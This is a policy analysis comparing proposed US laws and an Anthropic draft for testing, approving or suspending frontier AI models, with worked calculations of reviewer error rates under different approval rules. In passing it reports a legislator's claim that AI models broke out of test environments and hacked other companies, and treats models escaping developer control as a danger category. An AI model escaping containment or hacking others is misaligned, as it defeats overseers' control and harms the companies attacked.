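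Defenders' head start begins only when they get the model or learn what it found, and during the government's 30 days only officials have it. Officials can repair government systems and tell others about flaws. The Brennan Center explains that the order also creates an "AI security clearinghouse", through which developers and operators of critical infrastructure are supposed to find and fix weaknesses together. A power company can gain the whole month if testers report flaws there from the first day, but if they wait for the review to end, the month produces no repairs outside the government.

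Delay also keeps a useful tool from defenders who aren't on the list. A small software company can't use the new model to search its own code for the flaws an attacker would look for until general release. If the closed model's filters would stop most attackers anyway, the company loses a month of protection and gains little. If a jailbreak is as easy to find as Amazon's was, and unlocks far more, the company is probably safer if the model is held back until somebody has repaired the software the company depends on.

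## Approval designs compared on one example

After a month of testing, someone has to decide what to do with the results. The main bills before Congress would give that decision to the Commerce Department, but they differ over whether a developer must wait for its approval. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would leave the decision to a federal judge. A worked example can show how much these choices affect how many dangerous models are released and how many safe ones officials hold back.

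### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes Anthropic's draft and a narrower House bill.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who would test it | Status in early December 2026 |
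|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Commerce, by withholding approval | Independent verification organisations | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Commerce | Independent verification organisations | Revised version of a July bill |
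| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | The developer, which must be able to shut its system down | Not its main subject | Introduced in the House |

None of these is close to becoming law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three Commerce bills with a Republican sponsor.

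Senate leaders were working on their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. In September, Semafor called a bill by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, probably the same one, the only option with a chance before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

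Other proposals would bring in more bodies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The three Commerce bills would also leave stronger state laws in force. Jacobs calls this "a floor – not a ceiling", but California, for example, could then add its own sign-off. Representative Scott Peters, in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the July version of FRONTIER for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", which would add potential veto players.

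### The same three reviewers under different rules

Suppose a developer has built a model that finds software flaws better than anything on sale, and plans to launch it on 1 March. Three reviewers test it separately. As before, each passes 30% of dangerous models and objects to 10% of safe ones.

Under a majority rule, a dangerous model is released if at least two of the three reviewers pass it. All three pass it 2.7% of the time. The chance that two particular reviewers pass it and the other objects is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 6.3%. Any of the three could be the one who objects, so exactly two pass it 18.9% of the time, and the total chance of release is 21.6%. Majority rule blocks a safe model if at least two reviewers object, which happens 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of the time.

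Now suppose that all three reviewers must approve by a deadline, that each is late 20% of the time, and that silence counts as approval. A reviewer lets a dangerous model through by being late (20%) or by finishing on time but failing to spot the danger (80% × 30%, or 24%), which adds up to 44%. All three let it through 0.44³, or 8.5%, of the time. Each reviewer passes a safe model 20% + 80% × 90%, or 92%, of the time. All three pass it 78% of the time, so the rule holds back 22% of safe models.

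If silence counts as refusal, a model needs on-time approval from all three reviewers. Each reviewer approves 24% of dangerous models and 72% of safe ones on time. Cubing these rates gives a false approval rate of 1.4% and a correct approval rate of 37%, so 63% of safe models are wrongly refused.

The next table applies the closest rule to each design. In the last two columns, the reviewers share a verdict half the time, but each meets or misses the deadline independently.

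| Design | False approvals | False refusals | False approvals, half shared | False refusals, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One licensing agency, one review | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| One licensing agency, three teams voting | 21.6% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 6.4% |
| Joint review, all three must approve, no deadline | 2.7% | 27% | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| The same, silence counts as refusal | 1.4% | 63% | 8.4% | 58% |
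| Notice and waiting period, any of three can object | 8.5% | 22% | 19.5% | 16% |
| Outside assessor and one agency, either can stop it | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Court order, all three must object to stop it | 66% | 0.1% | 48% | 5% |

Reviewer independence matters most under strict approval rules. When reviewers share half their verdicts, false approvals rise sixfold under a rule that treats silence as refusal, but only from 21.6% to 25.8% under a majority rule.

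Reviewers' punctuality has a larger effect on safe models. If each reviewer missed the deadline 5% of the time, counting silence as refusal would hold back 37% of safe models instead of 63%. If each missed it 40% of the time, it would hold back 84%. If reviewers were late on 40% of dangerous models, counting silence as approval would let through about 20% of them.

A lenient voting rule and a lenient deadline rule also make each other worse. If silence counts as approval, each reviewer has only a 56% chance of objecting to a dangerous model in time. If blocking a model also takes two objections, 41% of dangerous models are released.

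If one model in twenty is dangerous, counting a reviewer's silence as refusal rather than approval stops about 3.6 more dangerous models in every thousand and holds back 385 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 108 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. This threshold would be lower if late reviewers usually finished a week late, because most of the false refusals would then be short delays.

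### A single licensing agency

Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to this design. The developer in the example would need a licence before 1 March and would negotiate the terms with one office. No other federal agency could add its own demands under the licence. But the developer would have no other office to turn to if this one were unreasonable, so a right of appeal would matter a great deal.

If the model later caused harm, the public would know which office had licensed it. But MONITOR relies on private verifiers for testing, so the office could blame them. A law could limit this by requiring officials to sign a statement of what they had checked themselves.

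Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is a good argument for it, because an applicant with a legal status can ask for reasons and a date, which OpenAI couldn't do in June. Opponents of licensing, such as Loesel, expect officials to use the power for political ends. Licensing could also delay releases, because a developer can't launch while an understaffed office works through its files, as chemical companies found after 2016.

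One agency can also run several tests. In the example, three teams in the agency deciding by majority vote make fewer errors of both kinds than a single team. This takes more staff time but adds no sign-off, and the developer still negotiates with one office. However, the teams share a director and probably methods, so their verdicts may be less independent than those of separate agencies.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal deployment and before release. Much of the example model's testing could therefore happen before 1 February. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The developer would bargain with the evaluators over what a test showed and with the Secretary over the decision. The usual drawback of good access is that evaluators who work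 beside a company's staff every day may come to see problems as the company does.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself and points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

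The bill would also let CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. These powers would let the centre bargain over far more than a launch date, but it would need much more money to use them well.

Their main criticism is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. METR estimates that the length of software task the best models can complete doubles every 110 days. At that rate, it would grow about 32-fold in 18 months, so the standards would apply to models very different from those that prompted the bill.

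### Joint review with a lead agency

None of the bills in the table copies CFIUS, the foreign-investment committee, although the administration's unpublished framework seems to resemble it in using officials from several offices. Under a CFIUS-style design, the developer would file by the end of January, a lead agency would collect the other agencies' findings, and all three agencies would have to agree. Each could ask for conditions, such as a list of approved customers, in return for its consent.

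CFIUS sends disputes to the president, and a similar rule would change the error rates in this example. Suppose a unanimous verdict stands, and a split goes to a senior official who is as accurate as one reviewer but ignores the earlier objections. The reviewers split on 63% of dangerous models. The official passes 30% of those, or 18.9% of all dangerous models, and the reviewers unanimously pass another 2.7%. The false approval rate is therefore 21.6%, and the same steps give a false refusal rate of 2.8%.

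These figures are the same as those for a majority vote. A consensus rule with escalation protects the public better than a majority rule only if the official gives weight to the objections. If the official has already decided what to do, as President Biden had over U.S. Steel, the three reviews have little effect.

In this example, about 29% of models would reach the official, while fewer than 0.5% of CFIUS notices ended in a presidential decision. The difference suggests that a joint review can involve a lot of bargaining, since CFIUS and the companies usually agree on terms or let the filing lapse and start again. An AI model reviewed this way might launch weeks late, on terms that outsiders couldn't connect with a particular danger.

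Supporters can say that a joint review draws on each agency's knowledge of banks, power grids or foreign spies. The objection is that responsibility becomes unclear, because every agency can point out that the others agreed. A lead agency can be held responsible for the timetable, as the Treasury is at CFIUS. Holding the members responsible for their judgments as well would require each to record its own finding before seeing the others'.

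### Notice followed by a waiting period

Under this design the developer would notify the government by 30 January and could launch on 1 March unless an agency objected in time. American chemical companies worked under a rule like this until 2016. Trump's order sets up a voluntary version. The Congressional Research Service leaves Congress to consider whether the risks justify requiring tests before some releases.

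The rule gives developers a date they can plan around. It also forces officials to set priorities, since a model they ignore goes on sale. In the example, it lets through about three times as many dangerous models as a unanimous review with no deadline, and it holds back somewhat fewer safe ones.

Reviewers and developers would mostly bargain over how long the review takes. A reviewer who hasn't finished by late February can object on thin evidence, stay silent, or ask the developer for two more weeks. Developers would find that request hard to refuse, so the actual wait may be longer than the legal waiting period.

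The design's weakest point is responsibility, because officials who stayed silent can say they never finished the review. A law could require each agency to send a signed notice on the last day, saying either that it had found no reason to object or that it had run out of time. The notices would take officials little effort and would show Congress which agencies needed more staff.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A notice rule could increase that risk by adding files on models that nobody had time to test.

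### Outside assessors, with agencies deciding

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres assess models while agencies decide. This follows the pattern of FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. The Commerce Department's standards institute would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. At present, the developer and the government can negotiate the list of partners without public rules.

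In the example, a research centre tests the model in February and sends its report to one agency. If the agency also runs its own tests and stops the model whenever it or the centre finds a danger, the false approval rate is 9% and the false refusal rate is 19%. If the agency simply endorses the report, the rates are 30% and 10%, the same as with a single reviewer. The drop in false approvals comes from the agency's own tests, but an agency would probably hire an assessor because it lacks the staff to run them.

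The *FRONTIER Act* would rely on private verifiers licensed by Commerce. Its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, required verifiers to show independence from the AI industry. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A private organisation would therefore do most of the weighing of errors from the earlier calculations.

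That text is unusually precise about who is responsible for a mistake. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed the standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to check models carefully, but also to report every weakness they can think of, which could make the serious warnings harder to notice.

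Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need these assessments, so a smaller company with a dangerous model could avoid them. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The text also doesn't settle the dispute over Fable 5. It excludes harm from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model, so Anthropic's evidence that weaker models found the same flaws might have done little to help its case.

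A developer would bargain with its assessor over access and the scope of the tests. Choosing and paying the assessor would give the developer more influence, a problem that Liu's research centres largely avoid.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a more basic objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which also depends on third-party audits. It argues that the most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. If so, nobody knows whether assessors would miss 30% of dangerous models or 60%. An assessor and an agency that could each stop a model would together pass 9% of dangerous models if each missed 30%, but 36% if each missed 60%.

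The administration is acting without waiting for Congress or better methods. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force, its body on superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors may provide evidence without becoming another sign-off, depending on how officials use their findings.

### A block only by court order

Anthropic's draft, described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), would let the model launch on 1 March unless a federal judge had ordered otherwise. An order would require a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only Commerce could ask for the order,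 and no other agency could suspend a model.

An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Blocking a release would therefore usually require an evaluator to notice the danger, Commerce to sue, and a judge to agree. If each independently judges a dangerous model correctly 70% of the time, all three do so only 34% of the time. The other 66% of dangerous models are released, while the design blocks only one safe model in a thousand.

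If one model in twenty is dangerous, this design beats a majority vote of the same three only when releasing a dangerous model is less than about 1.2 times as harmful as holding back a safe one. Nobody in the debate thinks the harms are that close. The figure that assumes independent judgments is probably too pessimistic, because a judge who sees good evidence is more likely to agree with it. But even when the three share half their verdicts, almost half of dangerous models get through.

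Critics object to how the draft combines these steps. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and on models that escape containment, though.

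*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the company's defence. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts should be able to act as quickly as they do over urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. His worry about abuse is reasonable, given that the company lost its two best products because of a letter in June. Cimino also wrote that the draft leaves export controls in place, which seems hard to reconcile with a ban on suspension by any other agency.

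Mowshowitz replies that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. For AI models, he wants officials to "take it down first" and argue in court afterwards. Cimino's own comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the draft's. A law could let Commerce stop a model for, say, seven days and require a judge's approval to extend the stop. In the example, a dangerous model would then be off the market while the judge read the evidence, and an official with a grudge could block a model for at most a week without a judge's approval.

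Under the draft, the developer would have a strong bargaining position, since Commerce would need its voluntary cooperation whenever a lawsuit looked doubtful. The judge would have to decide every question in the case, which makes a refusal easier to trace than an agency's failure to respond. According to Cimino, the developer would remain liable for the harm its model caused. But if no lawsuit were ever filed, Commerce could blame the evaluator, which the developer had chosen.

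In June, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Its October draft kept the power but made it much harder to use. The company has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and says it is open to discussing the rest.

### Suspension after release

The last design lets the developer launch on 1 March and lets officials stop the model later. The European Commission already works this way, and Commerce in effect did so in June. Several of the bills would add this power to their testing rules. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, long before the rest of the bill took effect.

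Suppose all three reviewers begin testing on launch day, their reviews take 10 days on average, as in the earlier waiting-time example, and any of them can suspend the model. They eventually stop 97.3% of dangerous models, as a unanimous review before release would, but each of those models has been on sale for about five days on average. Five days may be tolerable for a model that gives bad medical advice, but an attacker who wants a list of unpatched flaws in a power company's software may need only an afternoon. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

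Late objections also do more harm to safe models. The reviewers wrongly suspend 27% of safe models after customers have built them into their work, as Fable 5's customers had. Officials then have the stronger bargaining position, because the developer loses sales and trust every day the suspension lasts.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses whether a company can turn its system off, which any suspension requires. Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that companies can. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and keep the records that investigators need. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports it on commercial grounds, arguing that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". His argument works well for companies whose customers fear losing control of an AI agent, but it barely addresses who should be allowed to order a shutdown.

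Disclosure would matter most here among the safeguards the Center for American Progress wants. The developer is accountable for launching the model and the official for stopping it, but in June the public saw neither the evidence nor the reasons for the letter. A published order would let other developers learn what officials consider dangerous before launching their own models.
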